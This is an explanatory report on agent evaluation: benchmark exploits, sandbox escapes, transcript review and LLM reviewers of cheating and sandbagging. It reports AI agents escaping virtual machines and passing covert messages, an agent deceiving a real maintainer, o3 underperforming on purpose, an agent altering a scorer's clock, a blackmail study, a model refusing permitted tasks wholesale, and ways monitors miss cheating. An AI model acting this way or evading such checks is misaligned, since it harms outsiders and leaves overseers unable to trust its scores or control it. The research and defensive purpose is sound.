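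| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | Could text in a submission act as an instruction to the model grading it? | Mark off submitted text as data and test the judge with hostile submissions |
| Weak string matching | Would a wrong answer with the right keywords pass? | Compare the full answer or its meaning |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | Does something easier than the task satisfy the scorer? | Check the intended result directly |
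| Trusting untrusted output | Does the score rely on reports that the agent could have altered? | Recalculate them from outside |
| Excessive permissions | Does the agent have rights or internet access that the task doesn't need? | Take them away |

The classes overlap, and a flaw that is harmless by itself can become serious when combined with another. For example, open internet access doesn't help an agent find the answer until somebody posts useful material, such as a walkthrough. Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. In the last group, they ask designers to attack their own benchmark before releasing it.

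Working through 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark and revision is laborious, so the team built BenchJack, a coding agent that does the audit. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles anything the agent being tested controls. It then goes through the eight classes and lists the flaws it finds, with their location and severity. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have in a real run, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand.

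A working exploit makes a benchmark audit convincing. Someone has to judge each entry in a list of suspected flaws, but no judgment is needed when a program gets a high score without solving anything. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit achieved a nearly perfect score without solving a single task.

These figures measure how far someone could push a score, not how often models do so. Shao and colleagues found misleading passes to be uncommon or absent on most of the benchmarks they audited, so most of a benchmark's published passes can be genuine even when the benchmark is easy to exploit. This finding is less reassuring about future scores than existing ones, because training a model against a vulnerable scorer rewards the model for finding the vulnerability.

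Wang and colleagues then let the system repair the flaws it had found, attack the repaired version and repeat. They tried this on four benchmarks whose basic design had no fatal flaw. The share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop software, the share reached zero within three rounds.

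This is a good result for little human effort, but zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more, and a stronger attacker may still succeed. The result also doesn't extend to benchmarks with a fatal design flaw, which need a rebuilt environment rather than patches to individual tasks. An evaluator should repeat the solvability check after each round, because a stricter scorer can start rejecting honest work.

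BenchJack audits the benchmark, but the machines and services around it need an audit too. After its incidents, OpenAI told its strongest models to get past its security barriers and reach the internet, and spent hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the attempt, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI had already cut back its agents' connections, keeping some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", each of which gave them limited internet access.

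The agents also found ways out of the virtual machines, and a way to pass messages between separate machines through shared hardware. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, added monitoring for covert communication and reported its findings to the software's makers. TechCentral.ie adds that OpenAI contributed patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Other evaluators use some of the same software, so they benefit from fixes for flaws that most of them lacked the resources to find.

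An audit of an evaluation environment has to cover what an agent could do with the access it is supposed to have, as well as misconfigurations. On 7 July 2026, AISI published a case study in which it had used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Eighteen days later, AISI's agents began acting against real people through an internet connection. The search would not have listed that connection, because AISI had opened it on purpose.

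A finished system can differ from its design even after experts have reviewed the design. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems directly, although the designers had intended them to break into the outer machines first. This made the models' starting position easier than planned. AISI disclosed the mistake along with the results, but a trial attack on the finished network might have caught it earlier.

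### Does a closed environment understate what a model can do?

The main objection to this isolation is that it makes the test unrealistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. If an agent fails a cyber task because it couldn't download an ordinary tool, the failure is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the same model. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is also worse than one that is too high, because it may persuade a developer to release a model with weak safeguards. CAISI partly agrees, granting that full internet access may be strictly necessary for certain tasks or give the most realistic picture of what a model can do at its best.

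How much a closed network limits an agent depends on the task. CAISI's agents mainly used the internet to install packages, which an evaluator can supply without allowing any other access, so the objection to a closed network is weak for coding tasks. If an offline agent still lacks something, its blocked requests will show what it needed. CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites its agents try to reach, so that it can add to the list of allowed sites when a legitimate approach needs another one.

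For tasks that need the web, OpenAI uses a stored copy of it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material that agents can browse without connecting to a live site. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". This is the company's own judgment, but it has a commercial reason to get it right because it sells agents that browse the web for users.

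Stored pages can't reply, however, so an agent in an offline copy can't open an account on someone's service, persuade a maintainer to accept its code or wait for a victim to install something. Those were the dangerous parts of the July incidents, and measuring them requires simulated people and services. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks show that this is possible. But a model may recognise the simulation and act differently, which would make its behaviour less informative even if the test still showed its skills clearly.

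Zero Energy also suggests that a test differs from reality in many ways besides internet access, and that some of these differences make the model look stronger. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work properly inside nested virtual machines. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, AISI noted that the models might have performed better with improved scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance.

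Although the range was artificial, results on it differed sharply between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools in a way it had not seen on its earlier ranges. A simulated network can evidently reveal a large advance in capability, although this one probably exaggerated the advance a little because the models started from an easier position.

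In a commentary relayed by Diario TI, Callegari proposes testing in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations. Callegari offers no data to support the proposal, but the order seems right. A simulation that understates a model's ability can be improved and run again. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had never agreed to take part in a test, and wanting realistic results doesn't justify exposing outsiders to that risk.

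The objection does justify reporting the restrictions with the score. A failed test usually shows only that the agent could not do the task with the tools and sites it was given, but a reader who doesn't know the network was closed will tend to infer that the model cannot do the task at all.

### What remains exposed

OpenAI says complete isolation isn't feasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie. The strictest alternative is an air gap, in which the data centre has no physical link to the internet. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that an air gap would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the added security would be worth the expense. An air gap may be more practical for a small evaluator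 with a handful of machines, but only if it can run the model locally, which most developers of the strongest models don't allow.

Ordinary mistakes will keep happening. On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face breach and when OpenAI was already on guard, one of its agents reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates site names into addresses. The router in Zero Energy and the connection that Anthropic's partner left open were similar mistakes. No single barrier is reliable, so there is a strong case for using several independent ones. For example, a wrong network setting does much less damage if a monitor also stops the run.

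But the monitors may become less dependable. OpenAI claims that its systems currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but it acknowledges, according to TechCentral.ie, that more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

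No sandbox can stop a model from using an answer it memorised during training, such as the walkthrough of a puzzle, because the evaluator cannot delete the answer or block access to it. New, private tasks are the best protection, but each one becomes less private once the evaluator sends it to a developer's servers.

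## What does the route show that the score does not?

A transcript sometimes reveals that a model used a memorised answer, which no sandbox can block. In a SWE-bench Verified task taken from the Django web framework, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions never mention, so an agent working only from the instructions would almost certainly fail. GPT-5.2 broke no rule and the harness recorded an ordinary pass, but in its chain of thought the model recalled that Django had added the setting at around that time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model had seen the release notes in training.

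Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has read the transcripts behind it, a practice they call log analysis. They write that benchmark authors cannot foresee every shortcut, and that an evaluator will learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from paying for more runs. They consider this reading necessary but don't claim it is sufficient.

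Calling transcript review "necessary" is a strong claim. To support it, the review should expose errors that are unrelated to cheating and that an easier check, such as reading the benchmark's own tests, would miss.

### When the score is too low

In 2025 AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking puzzles. Nine models had tried each of 71 puzzles ten times, and newer models had higher pass rates. Staff read a sample of the failed runs, then used programs to search for the patterns they had found.

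One model, which AISI calls B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those runs, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered into the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness recorded these runs as failures, as it would for a model that tried but lacked the skill. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the puzzles it had refused. Recording refusals as failures is a serious error in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a criminal may find a way around the refusals.

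Other models gave up. They stopped using their tools and either summarised their progress, asked the user for help or declared the puzzle impossible. AISI suspected that different prompts might have kept these models working, but this study did not test that.

Finding B4's refusals did not require a close reading of 6,390 transcripts, because about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long and stood out on a simple graph of lengths. But someone did have to keep the transcripts and look at them, since the problem was not visible in the pass rates.

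Kirgis and colleagues collect further cases from other evaluators. Researchers at Transluce, which makes software for reading transcripts, improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, set such narrow limits on numerical answers that it understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. In many evaluations, according to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks. That last figure may overstate the effect of tool errors, because weak models make more of them and a run that contains one might have failed anyway.

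OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, from February 2026, is the most detailed check of unfair failures. OpenAI took the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the instructions did not specify. One task's tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gave the function another name failed.
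- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the instructions left out. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply to problems that o3 often failed, so they can't be extended to the whole benchmark. They amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If an agent could not pass any of those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left developers competing over about three points.

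This audit offers limited support for reading transcripts, because an engineer could have found most of the faults by comparing the tests with the instructions, without seeing any runs. The auditors mainly used the failed runs to decide where to look. The Django setting that GPT-5.2 remembered is a better example, because the model's submission did not show where the idea came from.

### The τ-Bench Airline review

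Kirgis and colleagues' own case study is the review of τ-Bench Airline that found faults in 25 of 50 tasks. The benchmark's scorer compares the airline's final booking database with the one the reference answer would produce. On some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

The researchers began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these to write a rubric, then gave it to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 along with the transcript, policy and answer key for failed runs. The models used the rubric to judge whether the agent obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's wishes. If it did both and still failed, they looked for a fault in the answer key, the database or the instructions. The researchers then checked every task by hand. This mattered because GPT-5 had flagged 12 sound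 tasks as faulty and Sonnet 4.5 had flagged nine.

| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer contradicts the policy | 9 | It cancels a basic economy ticket without a condition that the policy requires |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer's instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

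The nine policy conflicts are the worst, because an agent had to break the airline's rules to pass.

The claim that the benchmark had understated the models' performance by nearly half is based on average pass^5, which rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers excluded the faulty tasks. However, they did not repair those tasks and score them again, so the 40.0% describes only the other 25 tasks. The repaired tasks might be harder or easier than those.

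The review looked only at failed runs, but τ-Bench Airline also allows undeserved passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38%, or 19 of the 50 tasks. In many tasks the right response is to refuse the customer, which leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged. The idle agent's score is nearly twice the 13 models' average of 20.8%.

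Transcripts also revealed another inflated result on the same benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used τ-Bench's official "few-shot" scaffold, which shows the agent some worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on runs, it found in the transcripts that some of these examples came from the test itself, and it discarded every result from that scaffold. So some of τ-Bench's errors raised scores while others lowered them, and "understated by nearly half" covers only the errors that Kirgis and colleagues looked for.

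The other part of the case study measured how often customers talked agents into breaking the policy. A run counted only if the agent took a forbidden action that the customer had pressed for, so cancelling the wrong booking by mistake did not count. The scorer would normally fail both kinds of run, but an airline would want to fix the two problems in different ways.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

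An answer can also be correct when the reasoning behind it isn't. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) examined this in *Beyond benchmark scores*, for the research organisation Epoch AI. They asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 raw chains of thought that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, had written on FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a program can check.

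The model had answered 13 of the 29 correctly. The mathematicians found that it had solved most of those 13 as intended. In a "substantial minority" it had guessed part of the way, which Ho and colleagues call cheesing. On one problem, the model spotted a pattern, made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. About 75% of all the transcripts contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas.

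FrontierMath was designed to have problems that nobody could guess, so a guessed answer is weaker evidence of mathematical skill than the score implies. Mathematicians guess too, and a correct guess is just as useful to anyone who needs only the number. It is hard to tell from 13 answers how much weaker the evidence is, particularly as OpenAI ran the test and Epoch did not see every transcript.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded models on their reasoning. They gave 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Two experts marked each solution out of seven. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged two points or less. Yet leading models were by then matching top human competitors in contests that ask only for numerical answers.

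The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Some dismissed a crucial step as trivial, and others checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in one problem, but then gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

These marks do not prove that the same models' correct numerical answers rested on bad reasoning, because Olympiad problems are also much harder. The marks for the four best models may be slightly inaccurate, because their solutions were not fully anonymous and three of those models came out after the problems were public.

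The scores are also out of date. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, write that models have since made "remarkable progress" on competition mathematics. But they report that checking proofs written in ordinary language still depends mainly on experts, who are expensive. A low score from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how well current models perform, but their reasoning is still difficult to grade.

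Outside mathematics, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles in the style of ARC. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, which builds each puzzle around a simple idea such as "above and below". The researchers asked the models for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and judged whether the rule was the intended one.

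When the grids were given as numbers and the models could run code, o3 got 75.6% of them right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a wrong or unintended rule, as did about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right colour, but the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

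The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks. People saw pictures rather than numbers, and about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been bad rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. The model gives its rule as part of its answer, not in its chain of thought, and may have solved the puzzle another way. But Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they checked.

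When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the score understated how well the models understood them, because the models often worked out the rule but then drew the wrong grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

A newer study suggests a way to catch accidental successes without examining the model's reasoning. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, because a rule based on a coincidence is unlikely to give the right answer on all ten. The best model got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. False rules don't explain all of that drop, since a model that knew the right rule but got one grid in 20 wrong would still fail about 40% of puzzles by this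 standard. The study covered only models whose weights are public, so it doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that these group their representations of puzzles by the operation required, such as moving or recolouring an object. This is some evidence of real abstraction, even in models that make many mistakes.

### Harm in a passing run, skill in a failing one

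If OpenAI's agents had submitted the flags they already had, their scores would have shown nothing of the attack on Hugging Face.

Kirgis and colleagues list less dramatic examples, though not all of these runs would pass. Some customer service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. A test that checks the database would usually fail such a run, so this example mainly shows that some failures cost much more than others. Some web agents ignored rules about asking the user for necessary input. A scorer that checks only the finished task could easily pass those runs.

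A failed run may also show a worrying skill. In AISI's July tests, an agent that attempted a supply-chain attack made elaborate efforts to deceive a maintainer. It would have scored zero in a simulation that counted only successful attacks.

Limits on time and money also hide skills. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of simulated cyberattacks in which results kept improving as agents used more text, up to 50 million tokens. An agent stopped much earlier may have completed most of an attack. They also cite a run in which o3 reasoned that a good physics score would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly. Judged by its score alone, o3 would seem not to know physics.

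Not every failure is a near miss. When Epoch's mathematicians read o3-mini's wrong answers, they rated only about 18% as very close to correct.

### Does the route matter if the work gets done?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the route matters because people use a test to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. A shortcut may disappear with a small change to the scaffold or the environment, and an agent that took dangerous steps to reach its result may take them again. Some people argue that a success counts however the agent reached it, and that finding an unexpected shortcut is itself a sign of ability. The hotel's owner, who only wants correct bills, has good reason to agree. Kirgis and colleagues accept that such a shortcut can show some capability, possibly an important one.

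This reply is convincing, but they have not tested the prediction directly. Their persuasion results come from simulated customers, and they did not check whether the agents that gave in most often also did so in real customer service. The case for examining the route is stronger for safety, because the harm has already happened by the time the agent succeeds.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

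The history of SWE-bench suggests that fixing faulty tests instead of reading transcripts is harder than it sounds. The original benchmark came out in 2023, and OpenAI then had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 problems from it. In 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. After finding the faults described above, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The engineers were more likely than the agents to find tests lax enough to let incomplete repairs pass.

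So two rounds of expert effort still left a widely used benchmark with hundreds of bad tasks. Better design still helps. The ten test grids in ConceptARC at Scale catch some false rules that a reader would otherwise have to look for, and once someone corrects an answer key, nobody has to find that fault again. But the reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro used the models' attempts to find the faults. Reading transcripts is one way benchmarks improve, and even a flawless test of the hotel's bills would not reveal that an agent had deleted the reservations.

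### Do readers see what they expect?

A transcript can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader who expects to find deceit can probably find a sentence that looks like it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), which came from inside AISI, made this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The paper compared that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

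The ape researchers were enthusiastic and remembered the best moments, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they rarely counted how often the animals produced nonsense. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, eventually recorded every session and reviewed the videos. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

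Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming, including casual browsing of chains of thought and the retelling of striking examples. In one famous story, GPT-4 tries to hire a worker online and lies to him by claiming to be blind. Retellings usually leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also object to experiments without a proper comparison. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers on dangerous topics, and the models did. This is poor evidence that models hide their abilities, since they may have been following instructions. The paper also warns against words such as "pretending" when a simpler explanation would do.

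In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, researchers who study scheming replied that the criticism applies to some experiments much more than others, as Summerfield and colleagues had said. Aengus Lynch, who led a study in which Claude blackmailed a fictional employee, defended extreme scenarios as demonstrations of what could go wrong. His team had deliberately removed the model's other options one by one. José Orallo of Cambridge University wanted researchers to ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely. These positions are compatible, because one genuine transcript can prove that a model is able to do something without showing how often it does it.

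The criticism is a reason to read more systematically, not to go back to scores. Terrace discovered the error by studying a more complete record than anyone before him. Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec worked on both this paper and Kirgis and colleagues' paper, which recommends that evaluators report how common a behaviour is in passing and failing runs.

The τ-Bench review is open to the same suspicion, because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for unfair failures. However, a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, while random flagging at the same rates would have produced agreement on about 25. The faults are therefore mostly real, but the judgment on nine tasks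 depended on the reviewer.

Reading one run of each task would not have been enough either. When Beger and colleagues gave models the same puzzles three times, the models' rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

### When checking the result is enough

For some tasks, the result can be checked so thoroughly that knowing the route adds nothing. If an agent claims to have found the factors of a large number, anyone can check by multiplying them. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program then checks every step. A proof that passes is valid whether the model reasoned its way to it, guessed it or copied it from a forum.

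A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and the checking program has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it. Formal proof is also a strict test of ability, and a model that fails it may still understand the mathematics. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor slip can make the program reject an otherwise valid proof, and that formal languages make little use of the models' skill with ordinary language.

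A verified proof shows that the theorem is true, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could prove another theorem still has to read the transcript.

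## How are thousands of long transcripts reviewed?

Nobody can read every transcript from a large evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 study of its hacking puzzles produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word transcript and over two years of full-time work to read 6,390 of that length.

Evaluations have grown since then. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research evaluation in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens, which would be nearly 10 million words if all of it were ordinary English. Evaluators also search their archives after an incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and that AISI had scanned around 40,000 old ones.

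Language models do most of the reading. People decide what the models look for and measure how often the models are wrong. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed guide to this process, based on practice at AISI, CAISI, METR and other evaluators.

### Deciding what to look for

The question "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague to guide a review. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to start with the conclusion the review has to support, because it determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that deleted a database expects few cases and can check every flagged transcript by hand, so wrong flags do little harm, but a missed case could be serious. Someone estimating how cheating affects an agent's chance of passing has to limit both wrong flags and missed cases, since either could bias the estimate.

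People should then read some transcripts themselves, a step that Dubois and colleagues say is tempting to rush or skip. A random sample shows what ordinary runs look like, but reviewers find problems faster when they choose transcripts deliberately. The guide suggests runs that passed in suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Reviewers can cover more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some.

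AISI's first sample contained only failed runs, so it could not reveal undeserved passes.

Simple counts are the easiest way to check the whole collection. AISI found the long transcripts full of refusals this way, and also learned that two reasoning models from one developer had barely used their reasoning mode, although staff had set it to "high".

Keyword searches cost almost nothing either. One search in AISI's study found a usage-policy warning in 31% of the transcripts from a model the study calls B5. But Dubois and colleagues searched another set of hacking transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals because the models had worded them differently. Keywords are reliable for finding text that a computer always produces in the same form, such as "command not found", but much less reliable for anything an agent can put in its own words.

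### Writing the criteria

An LLM reviewer needs a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains the behaviour. For the hotel task, the rubric might be to flag a run if the agent read the later version of the program and used code from it in the repair. Examples would include copying the whole file and retyping the corrected line after reading it. Counter-examples might include checking an older version to see when the fault first appeared, or looking up the rule for leap years. Without counter-examples, the reviewer might flag any agent that looked beyond the billing file.

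CAISI found that its reviewers did best with concrete examples of both kinds, so it wrote a separate list for each benchmark. It also deliberately made its early reviewers "overzealous", so that they flagged, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Staff then read the flags and narrowed the rubric. Starting too broad is safer because staff can correct the rule behind a wrong flag, but they may never look at a run that wasn't flagged.

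The reviewers also needed facts that weren't in the transcript. They struggled to tell whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. They also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating, because puzzle authors hide flags in all sorts of places. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI supplied the official solutions. But an honest agent may solve a puzzle in a way its author never considered, so a final rubric shouldn't treat every departure from the official solution as cheating.

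CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript along with the rubric, the score and the intended solution. Each model names any type of cheating it finds, gives a confidence from 1 to 10, explains its decision and lists the relevant message numbers so that a person can check them quickly. The rubric includes an "other" category for cheating that its writers had not foreseen, and a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a pass. CAISI reported cases in which the average confidence was at least 5.

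Dubois and colleagues have seen LLM reviewers start solving the task instead of grading it, refuse to grade at all, and report passages that don't exist. Clear markers around the transcript help keep reviewers from solving the task, and requiring them to cite the relevant passage helps prevent made-up ones.

Reviewers also lose track of long transcripts. AISI got more reliable results by giving its reviewer one message at a time than by giving it the whole transcript. But a reviewer that sees only fragments may miss that an agent read the answer in message 40 and used it in message 900. As a compromise, METR splits the transcript into larger pieces and includes the first five messages with each, so that the reviewer can always see what the task was.

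### Measuring the reviewer's mistakes

To find out how often the reviewer is wrong, people label a set of transcripts by hand and compare their labels with its decisions. The set should include both flagged and unflagged runs, and some cases that were difficult for the reviewer. Ideally, the people labelling it don't know what the reviewer decided or what result the researchers expect. Kirgis and colleagues add that the set should exclude transcripts used to write the rubric, because the rubric will already fit them. A team that switches reviewer models has to repeat the check.

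Suppose this check shows that a reviewer catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An evaluator uses this reviewer on two sets of 1,000 runs, one with 20 cheating runs and the other with 300.

| | 20 cheating runs | 300 cheating runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Cheating runs missed | 2 | 30 |
| Honest runs flagged | 49 | 35 |
| Total flags | 67 | 305 |
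| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 89% |

The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but when cheating is rare, almost three quarters of its flags are wrong. In the first set, it wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest runs, or 49, and correctly flags 90% of the 20 cheating runs, or 18. An evaluator who published the raw flags would report a cheating rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. In the second set, the raw flags give 30.5%, which is very close to the true 30%, but mostly by luck, because the 35 wrong flags roughly offset the 30 missed cheats.

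If the error rates are known, the evaluator can correct the count. Let *f* be the share of all runs that the reviewer flagged, *h* the share of cheating runs it catches, and *w* the share of honest runs it wrongly flags. The true rate is then

(*f* − *w*) / (*h* − *w*).

For the first set, the formula gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Its weakness is that *w* is estimated from a limited number of hand-labelled transcripts. If the evaluator had estimated *w* at 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3.1% or 0.8%. The same errors would change the estimate for the second set only to 31% or 29%. Estimating a *w* of 5% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 hand-labelled honest runs, more than most teams have.

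For common behaviour, a corrected count can be good enough. For rare behaviour, people should read every flagged transcript and report the cases they confirm. In the first set, they would read 67 transcripts instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 cheats.

The same reviewer would be much less useful for searching an archive. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag 2,000 of 40,000 honest transcripts. An archive search needs a stricter reviewer or several stages. In Anthropic's wider search, for example, Claude examined only transcripts that showed signs of internet access.

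### How good are LLM reviewers?

The invented reviewer is about as good as the best one METR measured with MALT, a dataset it built to test such reviewers. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and confirmed that 1,014 were honest runs and 1,676 contained behaviour that could spoil an evaluation.

METR asked several models to score each reviewed transcript from 0 to 10, once for cheating and once for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). GPT-5 was the best reviewer overall. The best reviewer would score a random cheating run higher than a random honest run about 96% of the time, counting ties as half. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%.

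An evaluator also has to choose a threshold for flagging runs. METR estimated that its staff could handle wrong flags on about 5% of honest runs during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best reviewers caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging.

The cheating figure is more trustworthy than the sandbagging figure because it comes from models that cheated without being told to. But METR had only 103 such runs, so chance alone could move the 87% by six or seven points. METR had to stage nearly all its sandbagging examples. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, then had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the written reasoning. METR admits the staged examples are often obvious. A model that was hiding its ability could make the mistakes of a weaker model, and METR doubts that anyone could detect this from a single transcript.

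Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, the agent had altered the clock that the scorer used to time its program, but o4-mini gave the run a cheating score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found that reviewers had missed a few obvious cases, which it caught only because it was using other methods too.

METR also found that most reviewers rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which makes the threshold hard to adjust. An evaluator who wants fewer wrong flags would normally raise the threshold, but that does little good if the wrong flags already have scores of 10.

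The rest of MALT shows why hand-labelling matters. METR presumes that the other 8,229 runs are honest but estimates that 6% of those labels, about 490, are wrong. Testing a reviewer on these runs would count some of its correct flags as mistakes, so METR reported results only for the hand-labelled part.

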